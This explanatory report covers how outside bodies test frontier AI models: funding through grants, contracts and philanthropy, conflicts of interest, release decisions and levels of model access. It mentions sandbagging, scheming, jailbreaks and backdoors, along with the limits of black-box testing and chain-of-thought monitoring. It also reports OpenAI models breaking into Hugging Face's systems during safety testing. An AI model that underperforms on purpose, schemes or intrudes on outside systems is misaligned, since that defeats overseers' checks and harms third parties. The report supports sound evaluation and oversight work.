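# Third-party evaluation of frontier AI models: funding, test design and obstacles to rigor

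## Third-party evaluation and the people who do it

Third-party evaluation of frontier AI models is the testing of the most capable AI systems by people who do not work for the companies that build them. The testers try to find out what a model could help someone do, such as break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether the model's protections withstand attack. Some also examine the company itself, including how well it guards its models against theft and how it decides that a model is ready for release. OpenAI has worked with outside testers since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that by September 2026 there was a race to decide who should do the testing.

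Testing is necessary because nobody can infer a model's abilities from its design. A large language model learns by predicting the next word of internet text. According to *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, researchers cannot easily predict which tasks the finished model will be able to do, and this gets harder as the scale of training grows.

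### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developer is the company that trains it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a model can lose that status without changing. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyzes what a model does. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get past a model's protections.

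The most serious tests concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where they now get stuck. For example, a person with basic laboratory training might use a chatbot to make a known pathogen. Uplift is how much better that person does with the chatbot than without it, which matters because textbooks and search engines already offer some help. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering out dangerous answers, monitoring accounts and limiting who may use the model.

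An evaluator gives a model tasks and records what it does, while an auditor checks the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. An auditor therefore needs internal records, interviews with staff and a look at the security controls. Brundage and colleagues, who want such audits to become routine, insist on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Several of the paper's 48 authors work for evaluators, which would gain business from the proposal. The argument for auditing the whole company is that a model can pass its tests while the company remains a danger. Testers who see only the public product would not know if a developer ran a stronger, unreleased model internally, or stored a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where thieves could copy them.

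According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. The Frontier Risk Report, a pilot that the nonprofit evaluator METR describes in *Why donate?*, comes closer to an audit. METR assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

### Why developers' own tests do not suffice

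Developers test their own models, and they know their systems better than any outsider does. But Brundage and colleagues argue that people inside a company do not always foresee how a system will cause harm, and that close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves. The company also has a conflict of interest, because it competes on speed and capability while judging whether its own product is too risky to sell. A launch deadline pressures the safety team to narrow a test or sign off early.

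Publishing more would only partly help. Some details, such as the exact threat models for CBRN weapons, should stay secret, and readers of a published summary cannot tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result. There is some evidence that outsiders catch real problems. When the British and American government testing bodies examined models before release, they found safety issues that the developers then fixed. It is unclear how many of these the developers would have found on their own.

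The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, also sees a use for outside assessors. The most modest role in its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is confirmation, in which an assessor reruns a developer's test or checks that it measures the right thing. A quiz about pathogens, for example, might measure general knowledge of microbiology but little that is relevant to weapons. Reruns often reveal coding errors, or scores that change when someone rewords the question slightly. Assessors can also test the same question with their own method to see whether the developer's conclusion holds, and they can supply knowledge the developer lacks, particularly in classified fields.

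The Forum lets the developer decide when to bring in outsiders and how thorough their evaluation is. Brundage and colleagues want to limit that discretion and have auditors set their own criteria. They also note that auditors can compare practices across several companies and pass on the good ones, which no single developer can do for itself.

### Three forms of outside work at OpenAI

OpenAI divides its work with outside assessors into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and expert probing. In an independent evaluation, an outside team tests an early version of the model with its own methods and draws its own conclusion. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered offensive hacking, planning laboratory work, acting unsupervised for long periods, and deception. The cybersecurity and biology teams tested the model both with and without its safeguards, so that refusals would not hide its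 abilities. Several other teams could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to look for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

In a methodology review, the developer runs the tests and outsiders examine its methods. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. To find out whether a malicious user could retrain the model until it became dangerous in biology or hacking, OpenAI carried out worst-case retraining itself and measured the result. Outside assessors then spent several weeks with the test records and the training method, and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of them, recorded which, and explained why it rejected the rest. It argued that few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment. However, reviewers in this arrangement depend on the developer's own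 runs, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that a methodology review cannot catch faults that emerge only when someone runs the test.

In expert probing, specialists use the model on tasks from their own field and report their findings through structured surveys. When OpenAI was assessing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it gave a panel of such experts a version without safeguards that would answer any request. The experts devised their own end-to-end biological scenarios, then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming because the experts were judging the usefulness of the answers, not trying to break a particular safeguard. No novices took part, so the novice scores are the experts' estimates.

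### The evaluators

The best-known nonprofit is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It specializes in AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and in whether developers are on track to lose control of them. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* describes the group's aim as measuring abilities that lower the barrier to catastrophic biological misuse. SecureBio reports that all the frontier developers have cited its tests in documents accompanying major releases. Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for examining how models behave.

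Apollo Research used to belong in the same group. It specializes in scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with investors and a stated social mission, because, it argued, a nonprofit could not meet the demand for its work. Alongside its evaluations, it is developing commercial tools for monitoring AI agents, aimed first at companies at the frontier of building or using such agents. It may therefore sell to the developers whose models it tests. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

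Irregular, a private security firm, has tested what models including GPT-5 can do in cyberattacks. Larger contractors such as Booz Allen, a defense and technology company, also assess AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many existing evaluations look only at performance and neglect issues such as how often a model writes software with security holes.

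The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Terrill reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

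CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, chiefly of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed such agreements, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center also assesses Chinese models and can work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, a connection few nonprofits could match. But it serves industrial policy as well as safety, because its duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

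None of these bodies follows settled rules. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Some White House officials and AI executives also question the existing groups' independence, and told Curi that they are too close to the leading developers. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of an OpenAI security incident is married to a researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which took part in that investigation, says that it takes no money from frontier developers and that the appointment came after the investigation ended. People who work in evaluation add that their field has always been small and that former employees of the developers are well suited to judging models. Huo reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that Anthropic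 and OpenAI have been expanding their use of outside evaluators.

### How a result feeds a release decision

An evaluator's finding matters most when a developer has promised in advance to act on it. These promises appear in safety frameworks, in which a company lists the dangers it watches for and says what it will do about them. Twelve companies published one in 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, a summary of an international scientific report. The *Second key update* also reports that outsiders find the commitments hard to verify.

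In the usual procedure, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, the developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests those, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators can contribute at both stages. NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, notes that developers use findings from biological evaluations to decide whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict access, increase monitoring or change their release plans.

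OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. For weapons and hacking they run roughly as follows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help |
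| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| OpenAI's commitment | Sufficient safeguards before release, and security controls during development | Sufficient safeguards during development too, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified them |

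A group of senior OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. It can approve a release, ask for more testing or call for stronger protections, as OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership then decides, with oversight from a committee of the board, and no outside evaluator has a vote.

A vaguely worded threshold can leave even a good test inconclusive. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. An evaluator might measure uplift precisely and still not know whether the model meets the threshold.

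OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the training data included test material, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again far outperformed its predecessor. In expert-led trials against a well-protected browser and operating system, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and planned to offer the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI then judged the remaining risk low enough for release.

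OpenAI set the threshold, announced the finding and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. An outside result serves as evidence in such a process, and any further influence it has comes from legal duties, a voluntary White House framework and public opinion. The timing of the tests is also in question. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) treats the episode as a sign that some of the worst behavior can appear before release. Apollo Research has since argued that evaluators need to work inside developers, with the same access as employees, because tests of the finished model come too late.

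From the first funding to the final decision, the job runs roughly in this order:

1. Someone pays for the staff and the computing power, on terms that leave the evaluator free to report bad news.
2. The developer grants access to the model, and sometimes to a safeguards-off version.
3. Evaluators turn a threat into something they can measure.
4. Specialists build and check tests for cybersecurity and biology.
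5. Researchers compare people working with the model and people working without it.
6. Evaluators with the right clearances and expertise take on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.
7. Testers draw out the model's full ability with better tools, prompts, repeated attempts or extra training.
8. Analysts work out what the score means, and whether the model recognized the test or cheated on it.
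9. The evaluators, some of them working inside the company, publish what they can.
10. Developers and governments decide what to do about the findings.

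## Paying for an evaluation

Evaluating a frontier model means paying for specialists, computing power and sometimes human participants. Prices are hard to find, but government purchasing records contain a few. In October 2025 the US Commerce Department committed $331,800 to SecureBio in a first order for help with testing the chemical and biological abilities of AI models, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an entry in a contracts database. The order may have covered several tests or only part of one, so the figure is only a rough guide to the price of a test. Reviewing someone else's methods costs less. The British government considered offers of about £64,000 for an outside review of how AISI assesses risk, according to the UK government's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*.

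Salaries are a large part of the cost. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a fundraising post that METR has to compete with developers' fast-rising pay because it needs researchers who might otherwise work for them. Computing is often free because developers give evaluators tokens, the units of text they normally charge customers for when they use a model. An evaluator without free tokens would pay considerably more. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI trends and builds benchmarks, received $600,000 in July 2026 for its computing budget alone, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*.

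### Six ways to pay

Funding for an evaluation can come as a research grant, a procurement contract, a bounty, a commission from the developer or a gift from a philanthropist. An evaluator can also work for the developer without a fee, using computing the developer donates, but someone else must then pay the salaries. The type of funding affects who decides what to test, who controls the test afterwards, and what happens to an evaluator who reports unwelcome results. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual agreements can differ.

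| Way of paying | Who sets the question | Who owns the test | What the evaluator risks by an unwelcome finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | The funder chooses the field and the researcher proposes the project | Usually the researcher, who often publishes it | The next grant |
| Procurement contract | The buyer, in a written specification | Often the buyer | Renewal, and sometimes the right to publish |
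| Bounty | The sponsor, who announces what it wants | Usually the sponsor, after payment | Little, since contributors mostly supply test tasks; they may work for nothing if the sponsor rejects a task |
| Company commission | The developer, alone or in negotiation with the evaluator | Depends on the contract | Future business and access to models |
| Philanthropy | The donor in outline, the evaluator in detail | Usually the evaluator | The donor's support |
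| Free work with donated computing | Mostly the evaluator | Usually the evaluator | Access to models and free computing |

Evaluators often combine several sources of support. METR relies mainly on donations, with AISI among its supporters. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European Commission's AI Office and uses free tokens from developers. In the past, it also paid others for test tasks through a bounty program.

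Ownership matters because publishing a test's questions risks contamination. But if the questions stay secret, other researchers can't check whether the test is good. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, proposed a compromise in *Improving Capability Evaluations*, a call for proposals that closed in April 2025. Grantees would publish part of a benchmark, hold back a representative part, and measure whether models did worse on the hidden questions. The British and American government institutes had already used two benchmarks funded by an earlier round of its grants, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for hacking, when they examined models before release.

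### British grants

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research in March 2025, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Universities and nonprofits in any country can apply for £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so the fund could support between 25 and 100 projects. AISI publishes its priority areas, and applicants propose research that fits them. According to AISI's *Grants*, shortlisted applicants then spend about two weeks refining the proposal with a member of its staff. The applicant still designs the study, but AISI influences the research question before awarding any money, first through its priority areas and then by helping to refine the proposal.

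AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on their milestones. It used to pay only after a project ended, but changed the rule to help smaller organizations, according to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025). A small nonprofit must still cover the first month's salaries itself unless AISI agrees to an advance. Because payment depends on reporting, a grantee with an unwelcome result should still receive the rest of the money.

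The fund does not reserve a share of its money for evaluation. It supports tests, new AI tools and protective measures, on subjects ranging from misuse to human oversight of AI systems, so a project could win the maximum grant without evaluating a frontier model.

More is known about an earlier program, the Systemic Safety grants. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that more than 150 outside reviewers shortlisted 82 of over 300 applications, and that AISI chose 20 after a panel of experts assessed the shortlist. At up to £200,000 each, the grants cost at most £4 million. Only two of the 20 titles mention evaluation: an Oxford project on AI agents that operate computers and a King's College London project on whether groups of agents cooperate. A generous count would include a few more, such as a study of models that work out where someone took a photograph, and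 might reach a quarter of the total. None of the titles suggests a test of whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon or attack a network. The program was meant to protect hospitals, banks and other institutions that adopt AI, so few of its grants would have gone to evaluators in any case.

### The European tender

The European Commission buys evaluations to help it enforce the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, its AI Office can monitor developers and evaluate their general-purpose models, and the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. In spring 2025 the Commission invited contractors to bid to help with this work, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported. The tender was worth €9,080,000 in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

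Five lots deal with one group of risks each: CBRN, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, gives the contractors on all five a similar set of jobs, though the amount of each varies by lot:

- hold workshops with the AI Office that produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds;
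- build new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission;
- fit existing public tests into the same framework;
- write a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments;
- run red-teaming, uplift studies and other complex evaluations on request;
- brief the Commission regularly on new models, incidents and ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

The sixth lot covers all the risks. Its contractor must supply software, support for cloud computing and a method for running benchmarks, in particular complex ones for AI agents.

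FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and attacks models to find their weaknesses, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, a group that works on risk modeling. Three subcontractors supply threat modeling, CBRN expertise and engineering, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The work lasts three years. SecureBio (2026) plans to adapt its existing Virology Capabilities Test, write new tests for threats that no test yet covers, and measure how human experts score. FAR.AI also has a smaller role in the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on the sociotechnical lot, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). METR's contract with the AI Office concerns loss of control.

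An even split would give each lot about €1.5 million. If the CBRN lot is near that average, six organizations share roughly €500,000 a year for all the listed jobs. Large uplift studies would be hard to fund on that budget. Under this arrangement, developers cannot end a contract because they dislike a result. But the Commission controls the new tests, and secrecy makes it harder for other scientists to find mistakes in them.

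### American contracts and CAISSI's budget

The American center chose a looser arrangement, the basic ordering agreement, which settles the terms of future purchases before anyone knows how much the government will buy. In August 2025 it signed such agreements with SecureBio and four other organizations, including the consultancy Deloitte and the research contractor Battelle, according to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). The five organizations were to develop or supply whatever the center needed to assess the chemical and biological capabilities of frontier models. The agreements ran for a year, and the government could extend them by up to four more.

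The award notice gives a total ceiling of $3 million. Federal Compass lists the same ceiling for SecureBio's own agreement, and Signature Science (2025), another of the five, also cites that figure. It is unclear whether the five share one ceiling or have one each. SecureBio's first order came to 11% of the ceiling, and the agreement does not oblige the government to place another. A contractor that hires biologists for this work therefore cannot count on further orders to pay them.

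The center itself has little money. For fiscal 2026 Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. That is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This ratio would put AISI's budget near $80 million a year.

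In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and 25 other organizations signed the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which urged Congress to increase funding for NIST and the center. One signatory, FAR.AI, is an evaluator and might benefit from a larger budget for testing. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money. In November 2026 the center's allocation was still $10 million.

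### Company money

In July 2024, Anthropic invited outsiders to propose new tests, arguing that demand for good evaluations was growing faster than supply. Its call, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, gave priority to tests for the AI Safety Levels, the company's own system of capability thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic wanted to know whether models could attack networks as capably as a sophisticated group, help with CBRN weapons, carry out AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people or deceive their users.

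Anthropic also asked for tens of thousands of new science questions that would challenge graduate students, and for tests in more languages. It had found that few people have both deep knowledge of a subject and the programming skill to turn it into a test, so it offered to fund software that would let specialists write evaluations without coding. It hoped eventually to run regular uplift trials with thousands of participants. The call included ten principles for a good evaluation.

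It named no total budget or recipients and did not specify who would own the finished tests. Without a list of grants, outsiders cannot work out how much of the money went to tests that Anthropic's models later failed. Successful applicants would work directly with Anthropic's specialists, including the team that checks its models for dangerous abilities. Those specialists know which tests have proved too easy, which a researcher would struggle to learn elsewhere. But the arrangement also means that Anthropic helps write tests for its own models.

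FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is an example of the difficulty. OpenAI commissioned problems for it from Epoch AI, and later reported that its o3 model had solved 25% of the benchmark, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Open Philanthropy cautioned that OpenAI had run the test itself and had access to the benchmark. That access does not prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but readers cannot rule it out from the score alone. An independent run on hidden problems would have been better evidence.

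Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also contributed jointly to the AI Safety Fund, which dates from October 2023 and has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Their philanthropic partners were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor. The fund supports safety research generally, including third-party evaluation. It has distributed two rounds of grants, the first starting in April 2024, and announced new grantees in December 2025. The remaining money is for narrow projects on urgent problems.

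The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, originally administered the fund. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took over. The Forum now manages grants to researchers who may examine its members' products. There is no sign that it has used this position to protect a member, but the change removed a layer of separation between the companies and the researchers.

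### Whether the payer shapes the finding

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that AI evaluators face similar temptations, because many are small and one developer's contracts can make up much of their income. They cite research on financial audits in which such incentives systematically tilt findings towards what management wants, even without fraud.

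Companies pay credit rating agencies to rate their bonds, and this arrangement damaged public trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls it the closest analogy to developers paying their own evaluators. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to proposals in which government-licensed private bodies compete to certify developers. If developers can choose their certifier, strict certifiers may lose business to lenient ones.

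This evidence comes from other industries and applies to some evaluators more than others. Andersen had a second business to protect, so the Enron case is most relevant to evaluators that also sell products to developers, as Apollo Research may end up doing with its monitoring tools. It is less relevant to nonprofits that take no fees, because they have no such business to lose.

Funders' influence on which questions get studied is easier to see. Anthropic asked for tests tied to its own safety policy. Open Philanthropy accepted proposals for new benchmarks only if they tested AI agents and were relevant to global catastrophe. AISI favors its own priority areas. These choices are reasonable, and an evaluator can answer each question honestly. But if most funders care about the same few dangers, nobody may pay to investigate others, and a model can pass every funded test and still pose those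 other dangers.

METR tries to avoid the problem by refusing money from AI companies. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. Barnes once wrote that METR would accept donations from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now tells would-be donors that it refuses any donation made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. Barnes also acknowledged that free access to models gives METR a conflicting incentive. Several developers provided this access continuously for research, even when METR was not evaluating a particular model.

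The pilot that METR ran with four developers in early 2026 suggests that access can matter as much as money. In its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it had "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies". According to a reader's comment on the report, which cited a footnote about the terms, companies could leave the process at any time without public notice, and METR set a high bar for objecting to redactions and held back some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer rules in future on what companies must disclose. It deserves credit for describing these compromises, which a paid evaluator might not have done, but they show that an evaluator with no fee at stake can still have reasons to hold back criticism.

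### Effective altruism and its donors

Evaluators who refuse company money depend more on philanthropists, which has drawn a different complaint. Curi reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to effective altruism. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a threat to human survival. Critics also object to staff moving between AI companies and evaluators. For example, an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

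The financial part of the complaint has some basis. Coefficient Giving, which has long had close links to effective altruism, gave Epoch AI $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. METR's supporters include Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which both have roots in the movement. A donor who believes AI is extremely dangerous might prefer to fund people who keep finding evidence of danger.

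However, METR's donors also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Not all of METR's results are alarming, either. In one controlled trial, it found that experienced programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them, which does not help anyone who wants to present AI as unstoppable. One trial cannot settle whether METR is biased towards alarm, but it is better evidence than METR's personal connections.

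The risk of dependence remains whatever a donor believes. An evaluator that gets most of its budget from one foundation would have trouble surviving a disagreement with it, just as a commercial evaluator would with its largest client. Having many donors helps, as does having donors with different interests, since a foundation worried about catastrophe and a government eager for growth are unlikely to want the same result.

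### Pooled funds, levies and insurance

To break the direct link between a developer and its evaluator, Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, a leading company would contribute between about $10 million and $50 million, which they compare to what a large American company pays for its financial audit. Even the smaller sum equals CAISSI's annual allocation and would cover about 30 orders the size of SecureBio's first one.

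An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would have to show experience in red-teaming and good internal security to qualify. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. After a set period, an evaluator would have to stop working with a given developer and let another evaluator take over. British rules already require this of listed companies' auditors.

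The plan has weaknesses. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and they cite Meridian's independent management as a precedent. But Meridian had already announced its closure when they published the plan, and the Forum had taken over the money. Rotating evaluators would be difficult because the field has so few experienced teams and a new evaluator would have to learn each developer's systems from scratch. The formula may also miss developers that rent their computing, since they can train a frontier model with much less capital spending than those that build data centers. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which has since joined the European consortium and could gain from more money for assessments.

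The biggest weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. A developer could leave after a bad report, or stay out from the start while its competitors paid. The main argument for a levy is that every frontier developer would have to pay it by law. A levy would also make the companies that create the risk pay for testing, and a critical finding could not reduce the evaluators' income.

Compulsory payment does not guarantee independence, though. The Council on Foreign Relations discusses proposals modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms pay for their own oversight. FINRA requires governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from within it, but critics worry that the outsiders gradually acquire interests of their own and turn the board away from the public's priorities. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their conflicts of interest,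 limit how much they depend on any one client, and wait before moving between auditing and the companies they audit. They also propose that a separate body inspect the auditors, as an American board has done for accounting firms since the Enron scandal. METR staff have contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluators, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

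Weil prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that approved a dangerous model could lose its own money, so it would have a reason to hire strict evaluators and listen to them. Koivula and Tlaie also see a use for insurers, but they point out that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because the damage could be global. An insurer can lose no more than it owns, so its incentive to be careful would be too weak for the worst disasters, which are the ones CBRN evaluations are meant to prevent.

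None of these schemes would help an evaluator if the developer refused it access to the model. The European Union has gone furthest towards addressing access and funding together. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Evaluators in Europe would then no longer depend on developers' generosity for computing, but they would still need someone else to pay their staff.

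## Getting access to the model

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out what it could mean. It divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get. More of one part cannot fully make up for too little of another. For example, evaluators who have only a week can make little use of a large set of internal documents.

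### What evaluators can do with the model

Some evaluators get no access before release and have to test the public product. That is enough to learn what an ordinary user can get from the model and how easily its safeguards fail. But a low score on a dangerous task is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have refused. Limits on how fast customers can send queries may leave too few answers for reliable statistics. These evaluators also can't find out that a model is dangerous until the public is already using it.

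With black-box access, evaluators can query the model before release and read its answers, but they cannot see inside it. The developer may also provide a safeguards-off version, which lacks the training that teaches a model to refuse, and may let evaluators switch off the filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Evaluators can then measure what the model can do, but they still won't know whether the finished product is safe, since its protections are missing. Attacking those protections requires a version with realistic safeguards in place, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, so a thorough evaluation needs both versions.

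Developers can also let evaluators read the raw chain of thought. This helps evaluators tell whether a model scored low because it could not do the task or because it refused, and it may reveal dangerous reasoning. However, the chain of thought can leave out whatever produced the answer, so finding no dangerous reasoning in it is only weak evidence that there was none.

Black-box testing can also miss dangerous behavior. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. The evaluator may never think of the wording that would produce it. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior.

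Gray-box access gives evaluators a partial view of the model's internal workings. For instance, they may see the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. An evaluator who knows which answer would be dangerous can then calculate its probability directly, without asking the same question thousands of times. Gray-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the evaluator chooses. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't, and it is especially useful for testing models that customers can fine-tune themselves. If it fails to bring out an ability, though, the evaluator may have chosen poor examples.

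With white-box access, evaluators can read and change a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. They can also use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output, and fine-tune the model towards any goal they choose. Researchers have used these methods on models with public weights to uncover dangerous abilities that prompting had not revealed. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model, so it is unclear how much they would add there. To judge how the developer uses and monitors the model, evaluators would still need access to the company's systems and staff.

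### One test on three versions of a model

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 short-answer questions about hazardous biology. The evaluator tests the released version first, then the same model without its filters, and finally a safeguards-off version that has no filters and does not refuse. The results below are hypothetical.

| Version | Refused or blocked | Correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
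| Released version | 70 | 24 | 6 | 24% |
| Filters off, refusals on | 40 | 47 | 13 | 47% |
| Safeguards off | 0 | 78 | 22 | 78% |

The released version's 24% fairly measures what people get if they ask plainly, but it understates what the model knows. The model was right on 24 of the 30 questions it answered, which suggests greater knowledge, but those may have been the easiest or most harmless questions. With safeguards off, it scored 78%, so it can answer at least that share of the questions, and perhaps more with better prompts or tools. The evaluator should compare the 78%, not the 24%, with the scores of human experts, because a new jailbreak or a theft of the weights could give an attacker access to most of that knowledge.

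Turning off the filters raised the score by 23 points, and removing the refusals raised it by another 31. The safeguards therefore lower the score by 54 points for someone who makes no effort to get around them. A determined attacker might recover much of that difference, and the evaluator can find out how much only by attacking the released version. If the version without safeguards had also scored 24%, the model would appear to lack the knowledge, and a jailbreak would do little for an attacker.

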